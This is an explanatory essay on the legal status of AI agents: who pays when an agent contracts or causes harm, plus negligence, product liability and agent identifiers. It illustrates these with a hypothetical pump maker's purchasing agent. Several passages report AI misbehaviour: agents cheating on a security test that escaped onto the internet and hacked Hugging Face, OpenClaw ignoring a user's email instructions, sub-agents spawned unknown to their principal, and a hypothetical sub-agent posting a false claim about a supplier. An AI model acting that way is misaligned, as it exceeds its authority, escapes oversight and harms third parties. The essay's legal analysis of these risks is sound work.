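# AI Agents Without a Legal Identity: Accountability, Liability, Auditing and Shutdown

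## What it means for an AI agent to have no legal identity

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes a general instruction, works out a plan, and carries it out with tools such as email, payment accounts or computer code. Businesses now use AI agents to buy and sell goods, publish text and direct other software, but the agent is not legally a party to any of this. No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). This means AI is property under current law, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), so it has no rights or duties and cannot itself be liable. Every contract, debt and penalty resulting from an agent's work therefore falls on a human or an organisation, if it falls on anyone.

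Older automation follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. An AI agent uses a statistical model to plan as it works, which also makes its behaviour harder to predict, as Blycha and colleagues point out. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) illustrates the range of tasks an agent might take on with a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind: give the system $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To pass, the system might have to commission market research, agree supply contracts, arrange warehousing and insurance, hire people and set prices. Nearly all of those steps create rights and obligations for somebody.

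Several parties could usually be held responsible for an AI agent's actions. The principal is the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the developer trains the model it runs on. An airline that puts a customer-service agent on its own website is both deployer and principal. If a consultancy runs a purchasing agent for a client, the consultancy is the deployer and the client is the principal, while the developer may be a separate company that doesn't know of either.

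### Legal persons

A legal person is a human or organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Lawyers call humans natural persons, and companies and associations juridical persons. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor trace the word "person" to the Roman stage, where a *persona* was an actor's mask. The legal sense is still close to that of a part someone plays, such as debtor, owner, plaintiff or defendant.

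Legal persons do not all have the same legal capacities. Children are legal persons, but they normally need a guardian to make contracts or start a lawsuit for them. A company can contract and sue, but it cannot marry. Roman law recognised enslaved people as human but denied them these capacities, treating them as things an owner could sell.

Legal personality is not a measure of mind or moral worth, since the law denied its capacities to enslaved people and grants them to companies, which have no minds. Novelli and colleagues separate two kinds of reason for making something a legal person. An intrinsic reason is that the thing can reason or suffer and deserves protection for its own sake, while an instrumental reason is that the status is useful to the humans who deal with it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) relies entirely on instrumental reasons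 and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately. Its examples include the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 without any claim that it is conscious, and ships, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

Ships are a weaker precedent for AI legal personhood than they seem. DeMott observes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a ship does not appoint its own agents or control the lawyer who defends it; people do. Companies similarly act through directors and employees, who can be fined, disqualified or dismissed. According to Blycha and colleagues, the real obstacle to treating an AI system as a person is that sanctions work on an actor's body, assets or feelings, and an AI agent has none of these in the ordinary sense. Assets would be the easiest to supply,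 since a legislature could let an agent hold money. Whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally is a separate question, and even if they do, that would not determine who must pay an unpaid supplier.

### "Agent" in computing and in law

The word "agent" invites confusion, because computer scientists and lawyers use it differently. In the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, from which Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take the computing view, a rational agent selects the action with the best expected score on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived and the knowledge built into it. A chess program qualifies. It need not represent anybody. (Economists have a further usage, for someone to whom another person delegates decisions.)

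A legal agent, by contrast, is a representative. The usual reference in American law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal shows assent to another person acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees to do so. The agent must then be loyal to the principal, stay within the authority the principal gave, and follow lawful instructions.

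Software cannot enter a legal agency relationship. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) presents Adrian McCullagh's argument that "AI agent" is a functional label and that these systems cannot give legal assent, take on duties of loyalty, hold property or bear responsibility. Under the Restatement's commentary, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. DeMott classes the program with typewriters and fax machines, as an instrument of whoever uses it.

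An AI agent's lack of legal identity matters most to outsiders, because they cannot sue the agent itself. A human agent, by contrast, is liable for their own torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or defamation), whether or not the principal is liable too. In an example from Business Law Today, someone causes a crash while driving on company business, and the injured person can sue the driver as well as the company.

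A human agent who conceals the principal also becomes a party to the contract. According to Desai and Riedl, this is because a seller who does not know that a principal exists can only have judged the agent's ability to pay. The rule gives human agents a reason to disclose whom they represent. A program has no money to lose, so liability gives it no such reason, and whether it discloses its principal depends on how its developer and deployer set it up.

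The American Law Institute defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints and for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal. When one AI agent starts another, no person is in the appointing agent's position to bear that responsibility.

Powell thinks the Restatement has fallen behind the technology. Its commentary describes programs as instruments "at present", and Powell argues that the drafters had simple automated programs in mind, not systems that respond to events nobody anticipated. Powell would therefore recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. Powell seems right about the drafters, but a system that responds well to unanticipated events still can't pay damages unless the law also lets it own property.

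Desai and Riedl, by contrast, would keep treating AI agents as software and use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, chiefly by limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other companies' systems. They consider such limits arguably stronger than the discipline that law imposes on a human agent. They may well be right about preventing harm, but the limits do little for someone the software has already harmed.

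In practice, the relationship between a deployer and an AI agent resembles legal agency closely enough that lawyers keep making the comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that a language model cannot consent to an agency relationship, but lists ways in which the arrangement still looks like one: the deployer configured the system, gave it credentials and held it out to the public.

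### A purchasing agent, a debt and a false statement

Suppose Norwood, a small pump maker, sets up an AI agent to buy parts. The agent orders $200,000 of valves by email from a supplier, Calder. It also starts several sub-agents, which run on a different developer's model, to compare other suppliers. One sub-agent posts on a trade website that Calder's valves failed a safety inspection that they had in fact passed. Calder ships the valves, the invoice goes unpaid, and two of Calder's customers cancel orders after reading the post.

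If a human buyer had written that post, Calder could sue the buyer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents can do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them, although the agents are not legal persons. Calder therefore has to find someone else to sue, and each possible defendant requires some investigation before the rules of contract and tort become relevant.

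| Who might answer | Connection with the events | What Calder must find out first |
|---|---|---|
| Norwood | Principal and deployer | That the agent was Norwood's; Norwood's legal name and address; whether it authorised the order; whether it can pay |
| The employee who instructed the agent | Set the task and its limits | Who that was, and what the instructions were |
| Developer of the purchasing agent's model | Trained the model that placed the order and started the sub-agents | Which model it was, and whether a fault in it contributed |
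| Developer of the sub-agents' model | Trained the model that produced the false statement | That a second model was involved at all, and whose |
| Operator of the trade website | Carried the statement | Which account posted it, and who controls that account |

The order is easier to connect to Norwood than the post is, because Norwood wanted valves and the delivery address can be traced. The account that published the post may carry no sign of Norwood, and Norwood may not know that the sub-agent existed. Blycha and colleagues write that a company must register any subsidiary it creates, while an AI agent can create further agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which they act. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that if an agent spreads one task over thousands of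 sub-agents, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards.

### What a registered name and address do

To start a lawsuit, a claimant needs to know whom to sue, which court has power over that defendant, and where to deliver the papers that open the case. Hadfield explains that an individual's legal name and home address are often enough to settle all three. A business files equivalent details with the state where it operates, including a "registered agent", someone authorized to accept legal papers for it. The claimant can then sue the company without tracking down its shareholders. Leibo and colleagues call this being "addressable", and it is a large part of what legal identity means in practice.

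There is no public register where Calder can look up who is behind an AI agent. The agent has an email address and perhaps an account name. Hadfield calls it glib to say that "the user" is the party to an agent's contract, because the other party may have no way to identify the user. This problem was still limited in mid-2025, because the agents then on sale could not complete a purchase until the user had entered a name and card details. Developers are working to remove that step so that an agent can act for days without its user.

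Sellers have misjudged electronic identities before. DeMott recounts *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a 2006 American case. CSX sold out-of-service railcars to a man who introduced himself by email as being from "interstate demolition and recovery express". He dismantled the cars in CSX's railyard and took them away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. By the time of the lawsuit, Interstate Demolition no longer existed. CSX sued Recovery Express, which had shared its office with the man and given him an email address at its domain, and lost. The court reasoned that the address showed some association with Recovery Express but no authority to buy railcars in its name. Otherwise, it said, a night watchman with a company email account could bind the firm as its president could.

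Calder could easily find itself in the same position, and it might not even know whom it had dealt with, whereas CSX knew which man had taken its railcars. The passwords and access tokens that software exchanges do not solve this problem. Blycha and colleagues note that these credentials establish that an agent may connect to a system and what it may technically do there, but not whether the company behind it authorised the deal.

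An agent's lack of an identity hardly hinders a claimant when the deployer is obvious. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument, as Desai and Riedl report. The customer had always known whose chatbot it was. At the opposite extreme, Leibo and colleagues imagine a system that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no principal left to find. Norwood's agent falls between these extremes, as most commercial agents probably do, because a responsible company exists but it is hard to prove which one it is.

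Calder's difficulties come down to four practical questions:

- Who pays for the valves and the lost orders, and does that party have the money?
- Who can be found, by name and address, in a place where a court can act?
- Who can inspect the instructions, logs and models that would show what happened?
- Who can stop the agent, and any sub-agents still running, before it places another order or repeats the statement?

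There are three competing views on how the law should answer them. The first is that liability for people and companies is enough. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, for instance, reject legal personality for AI and argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons (Legal Theory Blog, *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, 2026). The second is that agents must also carry identification and appear in a register, so that a supplier like Calder can look up who is responsible for them. The third is that some agents should be able to act through a legal entity of their own, with assets that a court could seize. Supporters of this third view have to decide whether it is enough to link each act to a responsible party (thin identity) or whether the law must also distinguish one lasting AI actor from another (thick identity).

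These views are partly compatible. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will eventually need agents that can sue and be sued directly, but argues that registration is necessary either way, because a claimant has to find the responsible human or company if the law makes users liable, or the agent and its assets if the law makes the agent a person.

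## The view that holding people and companies liable is enough

Supporters of this view argue that existing law already settles much of the question. Businesses have used software to place orders, set prices and answer customers for decades, and when something went wrong, courts looked for the person or company that ran the software. An AI agent is harder to predict than an ordering program, but the people behind it can still be identified, and they have assets and a reason to avoid lawsuits. Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an agent's conduct to people achieves the practical goals that advocates of AI personhood have in mind.

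Desai and Riedl warn that if software became a legal person, it could acquire rights and liability shields, making the companies that relied on it less accountable. If the tribunal had accepted Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, the customer's claim would have been against a chatbot with no money.

### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for American states, covers automated contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

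Under section 9 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), an electronic order is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any way, such as by showing who held the password. Section 14 covers orders that no human looked at. Its standard wording, which the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) follows, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a human. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* section also has a clause leaving the contract's terms to ordinary contract law.

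Section 14 removes only one objection, that nobody at the company knew about the deal. The ordinary rules on mistake and fraud still apply. The Act gives some relief to a human who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, if the program offered no chance to correct it. It gives no such relief to a business whose own program made the error.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, turn this into a general principle that people should not owe a lesser duty because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. A principal therefore cannot escape a contract by claiming not to know what the agent was doing.

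The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under its attribution rule, the parties can agree in advance on who an automated message will be attributed to. If they have not agreed, it is attributed to whoever uses the system to send such messages. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

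The best-known court decision on a trade that nobody intended is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that needed no human supervision. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for when market data ran out. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the data. Quoine's software was automatically closing some customers' positions at the time, and it bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

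Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had traded under a mistake about the price. That defence depends on what the other side knew, and no human at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore considered what the programmer knew, from writing the program up to the time of the trades. It found that the programmer had not set the fallback price in the belief that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have considered how the trades would have looked to a reasonable trader who learned of them.

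### An order nobody foresaw

Suppose Norwood, the pump maker from the first example, tells its purchasing agent to keep the factory supplied through the winter. The agent reads a rumour of a metal shortage and orders $6 million of valves from Calder, thirty times the earlier order. Nobody at Norwood imagined this, and the company wants to cancel the order.

Under section 14, the lack of human review is no excuse. Norwood would have to argue mistake, and its chances would depend on whether someone at Calder should have noticed the mistake. If a salesperson at Calder knows that Norwood is a small firm, the size of the order should have looked wrong, and Norwood would have a good argument under the UN model law's optional article. If Calder has never dealt with Norwood, the order might have looked like an ordinary large sale. If Calder's own AI agent accepted the order within a second, no human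 at either company was there to notice the mistake.

*Quoine* is less useful here than its facts suggest. The programs in that case were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and the court relied on this when it treated the programmer's knowledge as the relevant knowledge. Nobody at Norwood entered a quantity of valves in the way that somebody had entered the price of ten bitcoin in *Quoine*. The developer trained a general model without Norwood in mind, and an employee wrote one sentence about the winter. A court could look to what that employee knew, but the employee knew almost nothing about how the agent would act. Mance's approach works better here because a court can apply it without identifying a person who made the decision.

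If a human buyer had placed the same order, one question would be whether the buyer had the authority to do so. Desai and Riedl illustrate the rule with an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The employer never mentioned price, but the choice was a reasonable reading of the instruction, so the employer has to pay. Ordering thirty times the usual quantity of valves would probably not be a reasonable reading of a buyer's instructions. Norwood could therefore argue that the order didn't bind it, although it might still be bound if it had led Calder to believe that the buyer had authority.

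With software, a court may never get to that argument. If the agent is a tool, its order is Norwood's order, whether or not Norwood authorised it. Treating AI agents as tools can therefore be harsher on the company that uses them than treating them as employees. Supporters of the liability view can accept this result, because Norwood chose the agent and could have capped its spending, while Calder could have done neither. Some businesses already act as if this were the rule. Desai and Riedl mention a founder whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. The founder honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

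### Negligence

Contract law is easier to apply than tort law here, because Calder chose to deal with Norwood. The false post about Calder's valves is a tort, and most torts require the claimant to show fault. To win in negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm.

Fault often depends on what someone knew or intended, and an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense. A company could exploit this by having software do things that would be unlawful if a person did them knowingly. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the people behind the agent by objective standards. The law would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would require those who designed, maintained and deployed it to take reasonable care. If a human in the same role would owe a duty higher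 than reasonable care, as a trustee or financial adviser does, the company using the software would owe it too.

Ayres and Balkin explain well why this is fair. American law sometimes protects speakers who were merely careless. A public figure suing for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts accept the drawbacks of that rule because a stricter one would frighten people out of saying true and useful things. A program cannot be frightened into silence and has no political liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the protection to it.

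In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal applied an objective standard. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer about a discount, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate. The customer did not have to show why the chatbot made the error. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages.

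Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that a defendant needs to foresee only the category of harm. This responds to the usual objection that nobody can be careless about something they could not foresee. A hospital that uses software to read scans cannot predict which scan the software will misread, but it knows that misreadings happen and harm patients. Using the software is then like taking any other known risk, and the court decides whether the risk was reasonable to take.

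Herbosch limits this argument to systems that perform specific tasks, and concedes that it may weaken as AI becomes more autonomous. That limit matters more now than it did in 2025. A scan reader can cause only a few kinds of harm, but Norwood's agent can email, buy, publish and start other agents, so many more things could go wrong. A court could still define the category broadly, as "false statements about suppliers" or even "unauthorised messages to outsiders", and Norwood could hardly claim not to have thought of these. But if the category is broad enough to cover everything an agent might do, almost any harm meets the requirement of foreseeability, and liability starts to resemble liability without fault.

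California has ruled out a cruder version of the objection, that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system cannot use that argument as a defence in a lawsuit. Defendants keep their other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. Norwood would be barred from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the post.

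What counts as reasonable care? Courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose that if no human approves public posts, there is a 2 percent chance each year that Norwood's agents will publish something false that costs a supplier $400,000. The expected loss is $8,000 a year. If an employee could catch such posts for $3,000 a year, Norwood would be negligent not to have them checked. If checking would cost $20,000 a year, Norwood can reasonably skip it, and a supplier harmed by a false post gets no compensation.

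The main weakness of relying on negligence alone is that victims bear any harm that remains once the defendant has taken enough care. Better agents could make this worse in one respect. Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that users should check a language model's output before publishing it, but they expected some models to eventually make so few errors that users could reasonably rely on them. A user who didn't check would then no longer be careless, and a person harmed by a rare error would have nobody to sue in negligence. With millions of agents at work, even a low error rate would produce many errors.

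### Vicarious liability by analogy

An employer, by contrast, pays for an employee's tort even if the employer did nothing wrong. Economists often defend this rule, called vicarious liability, by arguing that it gives employers a reason to choose and supervise employees well. Under a similar rule for AI agents, Calder would not have to show that Norwood was careless.

Vicarious liability, as it stands, does not fit AI agents. Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* explains that it needs a human employee or agent who is primarily responsible for the harm, and there may be none. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by Noam Kolt, quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks that agency stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Herbosch considers the discussions of vicarious liability and AI personhood misplaced for much the same reason.

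Ayres and Balkin would make people who use an AI agent answer for its harms as principals answer for human agents, but without the formalities of agency law. Courts would judge the agent's behaviour by an objective standard. This meets the objection that there is no human wrongdoer, but it requires a standard for what the software should have done. If an agent made a false statement about a safety inspection, a court could ask whether a competent human buyer would have made it. The comparison is harder when the agent does something no human could do, such as negotiating with four thousand suppliers at once.

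A related American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns whether a company that supplies hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a maker of human-resources systems, and was turned down every time. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged forty and over across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

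The agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, which is already a legal person and can pay damages, so the judge did not have to address the status of software. The case is a good precedent for supporters of the liability view because the claimant could pursue the supplier of the tool as well as the businesses that used it. But it depends on anti-discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and Calder has no such statute to rely on.

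### Defective products

The developer is often richer than the deployer and knows more about the model. Product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective product, sometimes without proving carelessness. American courts have hesitated over whether software is a product. Herbosch expects them to accept AI agents as products eventually, and the harder problem is defining what makes an agent defective.

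A claimant can't win a product liability case just by showing that an AI agent made an error. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a cracked bottle, and the maker is liable however careful it was. But most errors by AI agents come from a model that works as its developer built it, so courts would probably treat them as possible design defects. In many American courts, the claimant must then show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant is back to proving something close to negligence, with expert witnesses arguing about training methods.

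Herbosch concludes that tort law needs specific amendments but not a new foundation. Those amendments are substantial, which matters when the article is cited for the claim that tort law can cope. On economic grounds, Herbosch favours strict liability for developers in most cases where the victim had no say in the use of the agent, and finds that current American law falls short of that. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable in many cases.

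Calder would also struggle to recover its losses because American product liability does not cover purely financial loss, and courts sometimes restrict claims for it in negligence too. Nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, so Calder's cancelled orders probably fall outside product liability. Its best route is a defamation claim. Ayres and Balkin would hold the developer responsible for failing to filter and test for defamatory output, and a human user responsible for publishing without reasonable checks. In this case, an AI agent prompted the sub-agent, and no human decided to publish. Ayres and Balkin suggest treating the prompting agent as a product in that situation. Norwood would still have to justify letting its agents post in public without review.

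The European Union has gone further by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Clifford Chance, the maker of a defective AI system will be liable regardless of fault, as it would be for a defective microwave oven. The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

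Only natural persons can claim under the directive, for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Calder is a company with a financial loss, so the directive would not help it even if the whole dispute moved to Europe. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier through presumptions in the victim's favour. The Commission withdrew it after industry groups complained about the burden on developers. According to Clifford Chance, European law still does not properly cover harm caused by an agent that has no defect and acts independently.

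### Several defendants and the cost of proof

Several parties often contribute to an AI agent's mistake. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third offer it as a service, before a deployer gives it tools and instructions. Ayres and Balkin compare these parties to the firms that together make a consumer product, each with duties that match its role. This is sensible in principle, but each firm has a reason to blame the others. After a crash involving one of its semi-autonomous cars, Tesla argued that the driver's negligence relieved it of liability. Herbosch doubts that such arguments will often succeed, because American law can also hold a party liable for making someone else's negligence possible.

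The problem is worse when an outsider hijacks an agent and uses it to cause a loss, a case Adrian McCullagh considers in an article that Legal Theory Blog summarises. The hacker is liable but may be impossible to find. The developer and deployer are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. Claimants can sometimes ask a court to infer negligence from the accident itself, but that inference usually requires the defendant to have had exclusive control, which a hacked defendant did not have. McCullagh concludes that this leaves a gap for victims, and suggests strict liability or compulsory insurance to fill it.

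Even with a single defendant, causation is hard to prove. If a developer tested a model badly and the model then gave a harmful answer, the victim has to show that proper testing would have prevented that answer, even though well-tested models give harmful answers too. Herbosch calls causation a significant challenge, but cautions against overstating it and draws on medical law for a possible solution. A patient whose doctor was negligent often cannot prove that good treatment would have worked, so some courts award compensation for the lost chance of recovery. Similarly, if careful testing would have cut the risk of a harmful answer from 10 percent to 4 percent, a court could award part of the loss, even though it can't tell whether this particular answer would have occurred anyway.

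Another remedy is to make the defendant prove that it was careful. Companies would then have a strong reason to keep records of what their agents did, because they would struggle to defend themselves without them. Both remedies would help claimants a good deal, but outside medicine, American courts have mostly not adopted the first, and the second was part of the European proposal that the Commission abandoned.

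Jason Allen and Florian Gamper try to sort cases by how well the fault-based approach is likely to work. According to Legal Theory Blog's summary of their paper, they reject the idea that AI systems are mere tools. They argue that the right response may be ordinary fault-based liability, strict liability or a ban, depending on how transparent a system is, how closely people supervise it and how predictable it is. This is a stronger form of the liability view than the claim that negligence law can handle everything. If Norwood's sub-agents are opaque, unsupervised and unpredictable, the right response under this framework is presumably strict liability or a ban, and a person or company remains liable in either case.

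Clifford Chance prefers compulsory insurance for those who deploy high-risk systems, or a shared fund that pays victims without proof of fault, much as New Zealand does for accident victims. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents, which would give deployers a reason to choose safer ones. The firm expects such a scheme to take years to set up and to fit poorly with American habits of litigation.

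### Limits that come from commerce itself

One argument for the liability view is that fewer disputes will reach court than lawyers fear, because an AI agent acts on other companies' systems through interfaces that those companies design and control. A seller's interface accepts only requests with the right format and credentials, and usually passes the payment details to a bank, which makes its own checks.

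Desai and Riedl test this view with a hypothetical purchase. A historian asks an agent to find works on an obscure theory of evolution and forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy online costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have kept raising their prices in response to each other, as happened with a real book about flies in 2011. The agent places the order, but the card company declines the charge because it exceeds the historian's credit limit, and the agent reports that it failed to buy the book. For smaller errors, the historian could set an alert for large purchases or dispute the charge afterwards.

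Supporters of this view argue that the companies involved will keep these checks because none of them profits from mistaken sales. If one developer's agents caused too many disputed payments, sellers and banks could refuse to deal with those agents. Some sellers already resist shopping agents. In March 2026 a US court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent had used Amazon's site while concealing that it was an agent.

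The argument works well for consumer purchases by card and less well elsewhere. Businesses often buy from each other on credit, as Norwood did from Calder, so there was no card company to decline the $6 million order. A defamatory post involves no payment. For such posts, Desai and Riedl rely on account checks by websites and on training that makes models refuse harmful requests, but Norwood's sub-agent got a fact wrong while carrying out a harmless request to compare suppliers.

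Desai and Riedl also discuss OpenClaw, an agent that had two million weekly users in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and can execute any command the user could type, so it can get around some of the barriers that interfaces create. A security researcher at Meta had to intervene when OpenClaw ignored her instructions about her email. Desai and Riedl stress that the malicious behaviour found in one study of OpenClaw began with malicious users, which makes it easier to know whom to blame but doesn't prevent the harm.

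### A principal who can be found, can pay and has control

All these rules need a defendant. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real issue is enforcement. For two thousand years the law has dealt with nonhuman persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, through human officeholders who could be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act in practice but lacks legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it. Some American states forbid AI personhood by statute, which prevents companies from shifting blame to software but does not help Calder identify a defendant.

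Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have proposed a classification of AI systems that shows where liability stops being enough. Farrar reports that they compare the systems to animals in medieval English law, based on how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, with a clear owner and modest risks. An AI system that ranks emergency patients is more like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Freely copied models with no single operator are like foxes, which are mostly tolerated. A dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf, and in that case there is nobody for the threat of a lawsuit to deter.

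An agent that escapes its operator's control may still have a known owner. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had not expected this, but anyone could find out whose agents they were. The category of harm also looks foreseeable under Herbosch's test, since the agents were taking a test in computer security. Liability law could deal with that case if it came to court, but it would have much more trouble with the same attack by agents whose operator had paid for servers under a false name.

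Even an identified defendant may be unable to pay. If Norwood has $50,000 in the bank, Calder can collect at most an eighth of a $400,000 judgment, whatever standard of care the court applied. Knowing this, Norwood has less reason to spend on precautions. Compulsory insurance would help with payment, provided someone checks that deployers have bought it.

Liability also deters harm only if the person who pays can change what the agent does. Norwood can cap spending, require approval for public posts and choose a different developer, but it cannot retrain the model. Herbosch also notes that people are bad at watching a mostly reliable system for occasional errors. If Norwood doesn't know that its purchasing agent has started sub-agents, making it pay more for their mistakes won't lead it to supervise them better. Norwood might use fewer agents instead, which would be reasonable if they cause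 more harm than they are worth, but would otherwise mean giving up useful work.

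## Identifiers that tie an agent's actions to a principal

Liability law may give Calder a claim against Norwood, but it does not help Calder find out that Norwood was responsible for the agent. The second view keeps principals liable and also requires each agent to carry an agent identifier, a checkable label that links its actions to a record of what it is and who is responsible for it. Websites have long used much of the necessary technology to check who is logging in and what that person may do. But an AI agent is harder to label than a human user because it can copy itself, start other agents and disappear when a task is over.

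### What the identifier attaches to

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare an agent identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. The AI equivalent of that single aircraft is what the paper calls an instance, roughly one chat session or one run of an agent, with its own user and history. A label for the whole model would be too coarse. Thousands of customers may use the same model, and one customer's agent may misbehave because of its instructions or because an attacker has hijacked it, while the others work normally. The access keys that software already uses are also inadequate because they do not follow an agent from one website to the next.

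The identifier is a string of characters, with one part for the system and another for the instance. It links to a record, which Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest should contain at least the system card (the developer's published description of the system and its test results), a database of known incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this agent or were created by it. They would add the user's name only where the stakes are high, and might then show it only to the authorities. Such an identifier would therefore lead Calder first to the company that hosts the agent, such as OpenAI or Microsoft, and Calder would need that company's account records to trace the agent to Norwood.

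A website or another agent would receive the identifier with each request, while auditors, regulators and courts would get it later, from records. Before relying on it, they need to know that nobody altered the identifier's record in transit, that the stated author wrote it, and that it belongs to this agent. Chan and colleagues think existing tools can largely provide these assurances. Ordinary web encryption protects the record in transit, a digital signature shows who wrote it, and the host can bind the identifier to each of the agent's outputs with methods developed for labelling the origin of images.

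The paper leaves aside whether the author of a record is trustworthy and whether the record is accurate. This is a large omission for a claimant, because a correctly signed record can still be wrong. The paper itself cites OpenAI, which had released new versions of its GPT-4 model by April 2024 without updating the system card.

### One purchase under authenticated delegation

An identifier shows Calder which agent placed an order, but not whether anyone allowed the agent to place it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show both. They start from two widely used protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another, as when a calendar program reads bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who the user is, which lets people log in to one website with an account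 from another.

Suppose Norwood uses this system for its next order of valves. Its purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token (a small signed file) describing the manager. The manager registers the agent with the same provider, which issues the agent its own token, with an identifier and perhaps a description of its capabilities and limits. The manager then signs a delegation token, which authorises the agent to buy valves for up to $200,000 before the end of the month. The delegation token contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed that token. It also contains a web address where a supplier can check whether the manager has withdrawn the authority.

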